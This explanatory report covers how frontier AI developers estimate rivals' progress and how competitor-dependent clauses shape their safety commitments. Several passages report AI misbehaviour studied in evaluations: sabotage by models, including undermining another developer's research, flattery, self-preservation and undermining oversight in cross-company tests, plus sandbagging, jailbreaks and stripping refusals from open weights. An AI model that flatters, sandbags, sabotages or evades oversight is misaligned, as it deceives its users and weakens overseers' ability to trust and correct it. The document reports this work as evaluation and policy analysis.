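# How AI developers judge their rivals' progress, and whether they discount warnings from outside

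## What does it mean to be ahead, and what counts as ignoring a warning?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In late 2026 the American ones are mainly OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, which makes Gemini. Meta and SpaceXAI are also working on very large models. The main Chinese ones are Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. These companies' beliefs about one another influence how fast they build, what they release and how long they spend on safety work, and they mostly form those beliefs without seeing a rival's best system. Outside evaluators, academics, forecasters and bloggers also warn them when they think a company has misjudged a rival, the pace of the whole field, or its own model.

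### What one developer can see of another

An internal model is one that a company has built and may use itself but has not released. Some stay internal for only a few weeks. The blogger scaling01 (2026) reports in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Anthropic's employees had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026 and that the company launched it on 7 April, though the February version may not have been quite the same model. Others stay internal for longer. Anthropic finished training three further models between July and October 2026 and had released none of them by early November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, which reports on an 11-week investigation by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models.

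Safety is one reason for holding a model back. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen unnamed sources who said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Secrecy towards competitors is another reason. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential material that might help other developers move faster.

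So a company may want to know four things about a rival, and it cannot reliably infer the other three from any one of them.

A developer may want to know what a rival's released model can do. This is the easiest question to answer, since anyone can pay for access to the model, or download and run it if it is open-weight, meaning its developer has published the trained parameters. But when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards interfered with outside tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, recounts that testers had to choose between scoring a refused task as a failure and letting an older model answer it. At one testing firm, the older model answered roughly 8 percent of tasks.

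What the internal model can do is much harder to learn, for the reasons above.

Another measure is the rival's capability trajectory, meaning how its best model has improved over time and how one expects it to improve next. An observer who plots only released models can misjudge this. The blogger thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from Anthropic's public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same pace. With internal models included, METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate.

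Finally, a company may want to know how well a rival's safeguards work. A tester can see a public model refuse a request, but nobody outside the rival can see how it controls the models its own staff use. Those controls matter too because, as an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

### Benchmarks, the ECI and the time horizon

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions, programming jobs or mathematics problems, with a rule for scoring the answers. The score depends on both the model and the harness, which is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions during a test. Two testers can therefore honestly report different scores for the same model. A benchmark is called saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer distinguish them.

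Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, designed the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to get round saturation. The index combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model. Epoch statistically estimates how hard the benchmarks are relative to each other, using models that have taken several of them, and a model gets a higher number by doing well on the harder ones. This allows comparisons between models released years apart, even if no single test is still useful for both. The number has no natural unit, so an ECI of 155 means little without knowing what a model at that level would be expected to score on particular benchmarks. Anthropic calculates its own version for its models.

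METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which expresses a model's capability in human working time. Researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks and had models attempt the same tasks. A model's horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which its predicted success rate falls to a given level, usually 50 percent. People often misread the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models usually finish tasks much faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model works unattended for two hours. Nor does it mean that the model can do whatever an experienced employee does in two hours. The human comparison is closer to a capable new hire or freelancer who knows nothing of the project, and most of the tasks are software jobs that a program can mark. Multiplying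 the horizon by the same factor also may not represent the same amount of progress each time. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) recomputed the figures and found the step from 3 minutes to 30 much easier for models than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

### The backward-looking and the forward-looking gap

One developer is ahead of another when its best model is more capable by the chosen measure. People usually state the lead in months, which they can count in two ways. The backward-looking gap is the time since the leader reached the follower's current level. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level.

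Suppose the leader's model scores 160 on some index, the follower's scores 150, and the leader has been gaining 20 points a year. The backward-looking gap is the ten-point difference divided by the leader's past speed, which gives half a year. The forward-looking gap is the same difference divided by the follower's future speed.

| Leader's speed (points a year) | Follower's speed (points a year) | Backward-looking gap | Forward-looking gap |
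|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 20 | 20 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 20 | 40 | 6 months | 3 months |

The follower is "six months behind" in every row, whether it is falling away, keeping pace or about to catch up. The slow follower will take twelve months to reach the leader's present score of 160. If the leader keeps its pace, it will be at 180 by then and will have passed 160 a full year earlier, so the backward-looking gap will have doubled from six months to twelve. Whatever the speeds, today's forward-looking gap is what the backward-looking gap will be on the day the follower reaches the leader's present score. The backward-looking gap is a fact about the past, if one trusts the scores, but the forward-looking gap is a forecast that depends on guesses about computing power, talent and much else.

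Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026, is a good example. scaling01 estimated its ECI at about 155.5, between the scores of two OpenAI models from earlier that year. The backward-looking gap is therefore 4.4 to 5.3 months based on individual releases, or about 6 months based on fitted trend lines. The target for the forward-looking gap was Mythos Preview, which has an estimated ECI of 161. The trend line for Chinese models reaches that score on 7 March 2027.

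scaling01 reports this as a gap of 11 months, but the count starts from Mythos Preview's launch in April. Counted from Kimi K3's announcement, which fits the definition above better, the same line leaves a bit under eight months, and Moonshot's own trend line leaves just over five. Estimates like these can differ by a factor of two before anyone disagrees about the models. scaling01 also suspects that the gaps are understated, partly because American developers were holding back their strongest models.

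### Ahead at what?

The choice of test matters even more than the choice of gap. On a different index, compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, scaling01 put Kimi K3 only about a month and a half behind the best American models. That index gives heavy weight to short coding jobs and to tasks where the model acts as an agent. Kimi K3 was among the best models at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, but early results on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, put it behind an OpenAI model seven months older. Moonshot published scores on 35 benchmarks of its own choosing, none of which concerned cyberattacks, biology or chemistry, so a rival would have learned almost nothing from them about whether the model was dangerous.

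A general lead does exist, to a fair extent. Epoch AI found that models which rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others, with a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 across categories (1 would mean identical rankings). These correlations are high enough to make a single index useful, but a company can still be ahead in coding and behind in something else. Absolute levels vary far more than rankings do. METR (2026) reports time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software work.

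Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, goes further in Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*. He defines a lead as a set of tasks that a given user can get done with one side's products but not the other's. By that definition both countries lead, because some users need a model they can run on their own machines without the developer's permission, and Chinese companies supply strong ones. This definition seems right for someone deciding where to build a product, but someone worried about which company will first train a model that can do dangerous things still needs to compare raw capability in the dangerous field.

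### Three kinds of warning

A third-party warning is a specific claim of danger, error or a rival's progress, made by someone outside the company that must decide how to respond. It can be about a rival, the field or the company itself.

A warning about a rival is a claim that the rival is closer than the company thinks. One of scaling01's charts could count as a warning, since it shows Moonshot's trend line passing Anthropic's on the Artificial Analysis index in February 2027. But scaling01 finds no crossing on the ECI and gives reasons for preferring that index. An Anthropic manager would therefore have a reasonable argument for setting the first chart aside.

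A warning about the field is a claim that AI in general is advancing faster than people assume. thezvi read METR's November assessment this way, and wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build their own successors without human help, less than a year away. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reached nearly the opposite view from data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. In his reading, models handle far shorter tasks in real research work than the benchmark trends imply, and the gap is growing.

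A warning about the company itself is a claim that its model is unsafe or that its safety case, the written argument that the model is safe enough, is unsound. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's report on the risks of automated AI research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey on how people used the model, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

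The practical consequences also differ, because managers who believe a rival is close have a reason to hurry, while those who accept that their safety case has a flaw have a reason to stop. A company could be quick to believe warnings about rivals and slow to believe warnings about its own safety case, so its response to the first is not much evidence of how it treats its critics.

### Discounting and disagreement

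Discounting means giving a warning less weight than its evidence and its source's record justify. Rejecting a warning is not enough to qualify, because plenty of warnings are wrong. (Psychologists have a laboratory measure of something close to this, the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance towards an adviser's estimate that a person moves after hearing it.)

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows how close these judgements can be. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that, in the public version, the company said AI had "not yet" sped up research by a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, though it allowed that the true figure might exceed two. METR read both versions and calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. In its *Review of the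 "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

This looks like reasoned disagreement about an estimate very close to the threshold. Anthropic would have been discounting the warning if it had asked for stronger proof of 2.1 than of 1.9, but readers of the public version had no way to check whether it did. More generally, a company can publish the same sentence whether it rejected a warning on good private evidence or because the warning was unwelcome.

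A single case therefore settles very little, and a collection of ignored warnings that came true settles less than one might think, since nobody collects the ignored warnings that came to nothing. To show that discounting is systematic, one would have to count every warning, false alarms included, preferably from a list drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes. One would then compare outside warnings with inside ones. Here is an invented company in an invented year:

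| | Outside warnings | Inside warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 40 | 40 |
| Turned out right | 4 | 4 |
| Acted on | 4, of which 1 right | 12, of which 3 right |
| Dismissed | 36, of which 3 right | 28, of which 1 right |

The company dismissed 36 outside warnings, 33 of them correctly, so a journalist who reported only the other three would have a damning but incomplete story. Comparing the columns is more informative. Outsiders were right as often as insiders, but the company acted on their warnings a third as often. Of the outside warnings it dismissed, 8 percent turned out to be right, compared with 4 percent of the inside ones. This could be because managers set a higher bar for outsiders, but it could also be luck, since those percentages represent only three outside warnings and one inside warning.

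Real data would be messier. Employees can see the internal model, which most outsiders cannot, so their warnings may deserve more weight, and a fair comparison has to compare inside and outside warnings backed by similar evidence. Outcomes are also hard to interpret. If a company heeds a warning and fixes the fault, no accident follows, and the warning may be recorded as a false alarm.

The inside column also matters because companies may discount insiders' warnings too. Several employees of frontier developers told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are. Anthropic's spokesperson answered that the company may slow down or hold back even when doing so hurts it, and cited delays in training a recent model to allow for more security work. If the employees are right, the companies may be resisting unwelcome news from any source, and researchers who counted only outside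 warnings would mistake that for a prejudice against outsiders.

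## Which safety decisions depend on an estimate of a rival?

Many frontier developers have published a safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. In several of these frameworks, the developer's commitments depend partly on what other companies are doing. One developer promises to delay a dangerous model, but only while it has a clear lead. Another reserves the right to relax a safeguard if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. Both are considering competitor-relative marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose. To assess that risk, a company has to estimate what its competitors have, and a bad estimate can make it less careful than it meant to be.

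### Anthropic's three scenarios

Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, contains the company's promises about competitors. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic would consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. It would also consider it met if it observed or expected a doubling in the rate of AI progress that was plausibly due to automation and likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if effective computing power normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold.

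| Scenario | What Anthropic must know about rivals | What it then promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a highly capable model | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and to delay until it can |
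| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

Many situations fall between these scenarios. If two rivals are close behind Anthropic and one of them is careless, Anthropic has no clear lead and its competitors do not all have strong safety measures, so neither promise to delay applies. Neither promise applies if Anthropic cannot tell whether it is in one of the scenarios, and it concedes that it will often know too little to tell and will then have to rely on its judgement. It also says that it may pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so, but that leaves the decision to its discretion.

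The evidence is hard to get because it has to cover every competitor. Suppose Anthropic is 95 percent sure that any given one of its eight rivals will not soon have a highly capable model. If those judgements were independent, it would be only 66 percent sure that none of the eight will. The true figure is probably higher, because one published advance can help several companies at once, so the judgements are not really independent. Even so, the company could honestly say that it lacked clear evidence.

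The appendix also does not define "soon" in months. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If "soon" covers a few months, Anthropic will rarely be able to show that it leads in the sense the appendix requires.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold for automated research (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, did not count that model as having crossed the threshold. But the "in the lead" scenario includes a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so the condition about its own capability may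 now hold. If it does, the promise to delay depends entirely on Anthropic's rivals. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

Anthropic also disclosed in the prospectus, on 2 November, that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration in its own development until afterwards. It probably would not identify a competitor's acceleration any sooner.

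### How the clauses changed

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) traced the earlier history in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in London. Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments.

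In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception. It said it might lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. It reasoned that its addition to the risk would be small. If it did lower its requirements, it would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

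Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still set a strict general rule, a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026 the company replaced that structure with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which introduced Appendix A. Anthropic now distinguishes between what it plans to do regardless of what others do and what it recommends for the whole industry, and it will not commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

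OpenAI had no such clause in its first Preparedness Framework, in 2023, but added one in April 2025. The clause lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability (OpenAI's two danger levels) without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to "rigorously confirm" the facts and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer and share information to prove it.

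Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in 2024, did not address how rivals might affect its safety decisions. In February 2025, the company added that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025 but kept a narrower provision on protection against model theft, under which it may lower the recommended security level if a model is not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security.

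These clauses place the burden of proof differently. A company that knows nothing about its rivals has to keep its safeguards under OpenAI's April 2025 clause, but has made no promise to delay under Anthropic's Appendix A. The difference matters a great deal if information about rivals is usually as poor as Anthropic expects.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, argues that people overestimated how binding the old policy was. Anthropic could always revise it, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not hold to similar ones. That is fair, but a company that has to invoke an exception will probably face more questions than one that never made the promise. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI's researchers on balance prefer honesty about constraints to commitments that a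 company would not follow in practice, but they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

By then the idea had spread beyond those three companies. Of the thirteen organisations with a published framework in October 2025, Williams and colleagues counted at least six that referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors. The other three were Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Amazon is a borderline case because it refers only to help beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools", which might or might not include rival models. Meta built the idea into its "critical" threshold, which a model reaches only if a given catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. Read literally, two companies with equally dangerous models could both escape the threshold, because neither model would be necessary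 for the catastrophe. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test.

### Which mistakes loosen a safeguard

Suppose a company wants to relax its protections against biological weapons because a rival already offers an equally capable model with weaker protections. Williams and colleagues break the decision into three steps, and the company can make a mistake at each.

Before a company relaxes its safeguards because of a rival's model, it has to establish that the model has crossed the relevant capability threshold. Overrating the rival is the dangerous mistake, because the company would then relax its safeguards in response to a danger that did not yet exist. Public claims may exaggerate what a model can do or rest on tests that are not comparable. Developers struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stricter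 protections while still trying to determine whether the model needed them.

The company then has to compare its safeguards with the rival's, and the dangerous mistake is to underrate the rival's. Developers keep some safeguards secret and apply others before release, so an outsider who tests the finished product will not see them all. Two companies can also reach similar protection by different methods. For example, one might filter its training data while the other trains its model to refuse harmful requests. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, which makes a reliable comparison unlikely.

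Even if both judgements are right, the company has to show that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. For deliberate misuse, this requires that criminals know about the rival's weaker model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two models together. A subscriber to a famous chatbot may never have heard of the more dangerous alternative, or may lack the hardware to run it.

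For accidents, the argument is weaker still. If a model sometimes gives harmful medical advice, a second company that drops its protections exposes a second set of users. Each additional risky model also raises the chance that a company loses control of one. In the GovAI brief's example, one risky model has a 1 percent chance of this, and two have roughly double that. With ten, the chance would be 9.6 percent if the risks were independent, although each company could truthfully describe its own contribution as 1 percent.

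The GovAI brief predates Appendix A, but the same two mistakes can loosen Anthropic's newer promises:

| Mistake about a rival | OpenAI's clause of April 2025 | Anthropic's Appendix A of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overrating its capability | OpenAI may relax its safeguards too early | Anthropic may think it has lost its lead and stop delaying |
| Underrating its capability | OpenAI keeps its safeguards | Anthropic may delay for longer than it promised |
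| Underrating its safeguards | OpenAI may relax its own | Anthropic may think a rival is careless, so that its promise to match careful rivals lapses |
| Overrating its safeguards | OpenAI keeps its own | Anthropic may hold itself to a standard that its rivals do not meet |

The mistakes that lead to too much caution cost the company money and delay its work. The other two, which lead to too little caution, can harm the public and are also convenient for a company in a hurry. Williams and colleagues suspect that companies will tend to overrate their own protections and underrate their competitors', and that commercial pressure will make this worse.

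Williams and colleagues also doubt that perfect information would solve the problem. One defector could prompt every other company to lower its safeguards, a risk that game theorists have included in formal models of AI races. Or each company could make a series of small, defensible reductions that add up to a large one. A company that relaxed its safeguards because a competitor had done so might also be liable for the harm that followed. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause the disease. Each mine owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet some courts would hold all five liable. The brief describes what could go wrong, but does not establish that any company has relaxed a safeguard because it misjudged a competitor.

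### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic defends its approach as an answer to a collective action problem, since the danger to the public depends on every developer's models. If one company stopped to build better safeguards while others carried on without them, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research and influence events. This could leave the world less safe. Anthropic acknowledges that this had not yet happened, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

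OpenAI's more specific justification is that a rival's poorly protected model limits how much good OpenAI's own protections can do. This is persuasive for some kinds of misuse. If anyone can download a model that helps with a cyberattack, a stricter filter on another company's model mainly inconveniences legitimate users and less informed criminals, and that company might do more good by spending the money on cyber defence. The argument is less persuasive for the risk that a company loses control of its own model, because a rival's recklessness does not reduce that risk.

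Amodei has another reason for wanting to stay in front. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts a responsible practice and competitors copy it to attract staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. He thinks this works best for the leader, though he admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. He adds in a footnote that it also works to some extent for companies that are not leading.

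That footnote weakens the case against pausing alone, because it implies that a company that fell behind would lose only some of its influence. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a similar point and argues that Anthropic draws others into two races, one to adopt better practices and one to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If Anthropic's best practices are inadequate, as thezvi believes, the first race does not make up for the second.

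The policy advocate Nathan Calvin has accused Anthropic of abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about the risk. His list of complaints, which thezvi reviews in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also includes a comment from the company that "you can't do safety from second place", which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's footnote. Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions, including aggressive filtering of biology requests and the delay of Mythos. thezvi accepts that these were expensive but thinks that other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

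The argument against one developer pausing alone assumes that its rivals would carry on, that they are less careful, and that the pause would last long enough for them to catch up. Each assumption relies on an estimate about other companies. The third depends on the forward-looking gap, which is the time a follower will need to reach the leader's current level. If the leader stops completely, a pause shorter than that gap reduces the lead but doesn't end it.

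Anthropic has since tried something like this. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Mathur reports that it also postponed training its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

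A six-week pause in releases is not trivial, since it is nearly half as long as a three-month lead over an American rival. If nobody overtakes Anthropic, or if Anthropic keeps its influence after being overtaken, the case against pausing unilaterally will look weaker. The test is imperfect because Anthropic could still use its internal models to speed up research during the pause.

### What Anthropic's risk reports contain about competitors

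Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months to explain why it thinks its work is safe enough to continue. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve the report and then pass it to the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to hold the company to its public mission.

If Anthropic concludes that systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and defends going ahead partly on the ground that rivals pose the risk anyway, its report must include a competitive landscape analysis. This analysis sets out what Anthropic knows about how its current and future models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors. Anthropic must also explain how the comparison affected its assessment of the risk, what benefits it sees in continuing, and what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation.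 If the argument about rivals plays a major role in the decision, both the Board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report.

The ratings in the two reports so far seem to fall short of that condition. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from automated research "very low" and the risk from novel chemical or biological weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty. It rated the risks from sabotage by AI models and from the production of known types of chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible". METR found the support for the automated research rating inadequate.

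For each danger, Anthropic set out to assess both "marginal" and "absolute" risk. Marginal risk is what its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, so estimating it requires some view of those systems. Absolute risk is the risk there would be if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. Anthropic can estimate this without knowing anything about its rivals, and it needs the landscape analysis, which compares it with them, only if absolute risk is high.

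In the February report, Anthropic also expected some other frontier developers to use Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. It considers eight specific ways a model could commit sabotage, one of which is undermining research at another well-resourced AI developer. Anthropic's assessment of its own model therefore depends a little on how its rivals supervise Claude, and it admits that it knows less about this than about internal use.

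The August report raised two of the four ratings, but neither went above "low", according to a security blogger's account, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). One rose after Anthropic disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in its chemical and biological filters for eleven months. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi approves of the company again covering both absolute and marginal risk. The Trust could have asked for an external review but did not, and thezvi thought it should ask for one next time.

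In February Anthropic also argued that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because continuing kept the company in a position to do beneficial things. This argument involves rivals too, since the value of that position depends on who would hold it otherwise. But the rule on approval by the Board and the Trust covers arguments about marginal risk, and this one is about benefits, so the company can apparently rely on a belief about its rivals here without triggering the stricter procedure.

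### How far the lead over China limits a slowdown

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, applies the same kind of reasoning to countries. According to his summary in the sequel, he proposed that companies give embedded outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. He still considers halting AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

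If that is a fixed requirement, the lead over Chinese developers limits how much everyone else can slow down. American companies a few months apart could slow down together and keep their order if an agreement covered them all. Without an agreement with China, its developers would keep going. Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones.

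How long such a lead lasts depends on both sides' speed. Suppose the American frontier is 10 points ahead on some index and Chinese developers gain 20 points a year. If the Americans stopped, they would lose the lead in six months. If they slowed to 10 points a year, they would lose it in a year. If export controls also held Chinese developers to 15 points a year, the lead would last two years. Someone who wants to slow down might therefore also want strict export controls, although the controls could make it harder to get China to cooperate.

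The estimate of the rival therefore determines the size of the slowdown. A government that thought Chinese developers were gaining 20 points a year when they were gaining 30 would expect a half-speed policy to be safe for twelve months, but would lose the lead in six. If it overestimated their gains, it would slow down less than it safely could and lose time for safety work. Amodei's range of six to twelve months already spans a factor of two. It also seems to describe how far behind Chinese developers are now, whereas a slowdown depends on how fast they will catch up.

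## How can a developer measure a model that a rival has released?

Other people can check Amodei's estimate that Chinese models are six to twelve months behind, at least for released models. A developer can test a rival's model through its public interface, read what the rival has published about it, or rely on independent evaluators. If the model is open-weight, the developer can also run it on its own computers. The estimates vary a good deal. For GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, published figures for the backward-looking gap range from 3.4 months to almost seven.

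### Testing through the rival's interface

The most direct method is to pay for access to the rival's model and give it the same tasks, in the same harness, as one's own. Frontier developers already compare their own models in a similar way. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a "relative capability assessment", in which a developer infers how risky a new model is by comparing it with models it has already evaluated. The developer can conclude that the risk is acceptable if the new model is weaker than one it judged safe without safeguards, or if the new model is about as capable as one that particular safeguards made safe and will have similar safeguards itself. If the new model is more capable than every model it is compared with, the developer has to assess how close it is to a dangerous threshold, which may require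 slower tests that involve human experts.

The report does not specifically discuss rivals' models, but the method applies to them fairly well. A developer can prompt both models in the same way and repeat each test with varied wording. Some of the Frontier Model Forum's other advice is harder to apply to a rival's model. The Forum says testers should check that the test questions were not in the training data, but a developer cannot see a rival's training data. Testers should also work out whether a low score reflects inability, a refusal to answer or deliberate underperformance (sandbagging). Refusals complicated outside tests of Claude Fable 5.

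The Frontier Model Forum also advises developers to err towards further testing, because missing a dangerous capability is worse than running an unnecessary test. This advice makes sense for a developer's own model, but overrating a rival is the dangerous mistake when a company wants to relax a safeguard because of that rival.

Terms of service can also restrict testing by competitors. In August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaching its terms, which forbid customers from using the service to build competing products or train competing models. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare it with its own models, and replied that evaluating other companies' systems was standard in the industry. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. It is not very clear where benchmarking ends and product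 development begins, though, and the rival decides which uses to allow. A competitor that sends a model many thousands of questions to test it can also look much like one that is collecting answers to train its own model, a practice called distillation.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

The two companies had already tried a more cooperative arrangement. In the early summer of 2025, each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results that August. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its own models so that the safeguards would not interfere with the tests.

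Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for flattery, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse and attempts to undermine oversight. It judged o3 at least as well behaved overall as its own models, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to cooperate with simulated misuse. All the models except o3, Anthropic's included, had some problem with flattery. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which did well when instructions conflicted but resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke false statements, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

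Through the exchange, each company learned more about how the other's models behave than it would have as an ordinary customer. They learned much less about who was ahead, because most of the tests measured behaviour rather than capability. The tests also covered only released models, and OpenAI launched GPT-5 before the results came out. OpenAI cautioned against treating the results as a like-for-like comparison, since each company knew its own models far better.

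### What the rival publishes about its own model

A rival usually releases a system card or technical report with a new model, describing how the model performed in the rival's own tests. These documents are free and quick to read, but the rival chooses what to put in them.

In April 2026, DeepSeek published scores that put its V4 Pro model level with American models about two months old. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), ran its own tests and put V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test that CAISI had written and kept private. Z.ai reported no results on cyberattacks or safeguards.

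Z.ai and DeepSeek do not seem to have invented their scores. CAISI reproduced both companies' scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Z.ai's score on a mathematics competition. A rival can therefore believe the individual scores but still be misled by which ones the companies chose to report.

### Independent evaluators and open weights

Government testers sometimes get better access to a model than a competitor could buy. When CAISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it used versions with their external safeguards switched off, so refusals lowered the scores less. GPT-5.5 solved 70.5 percent of 285 hard security puzzles, Mythos Preview 65.6 percent and Opus 4.8 48.4 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic may learn more about each other's models from figures like these than from their own tests of the public versions.

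A competitor can do much of this itself if the model is open-weight. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers. It used a compressed version because Z.ai seems to serve the same one to customers, and it reproduced the published scores to check that neither the compression nor a wrong setting had lowered the model's performance. Running a model this way also keeps the test questions secret from its maker. Anyone with the weights can also alter a model so that it no longer refuses requests, though CAISI did not test models altered in that way.

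Testing a model is harder before its weights are released. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, examined Kimi K3 while only Moonshot AI was hosting it, and the hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In their preliminary assessment, they estimated the model's overall cyber capability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the estimate has a wider margin of error than those for other models.

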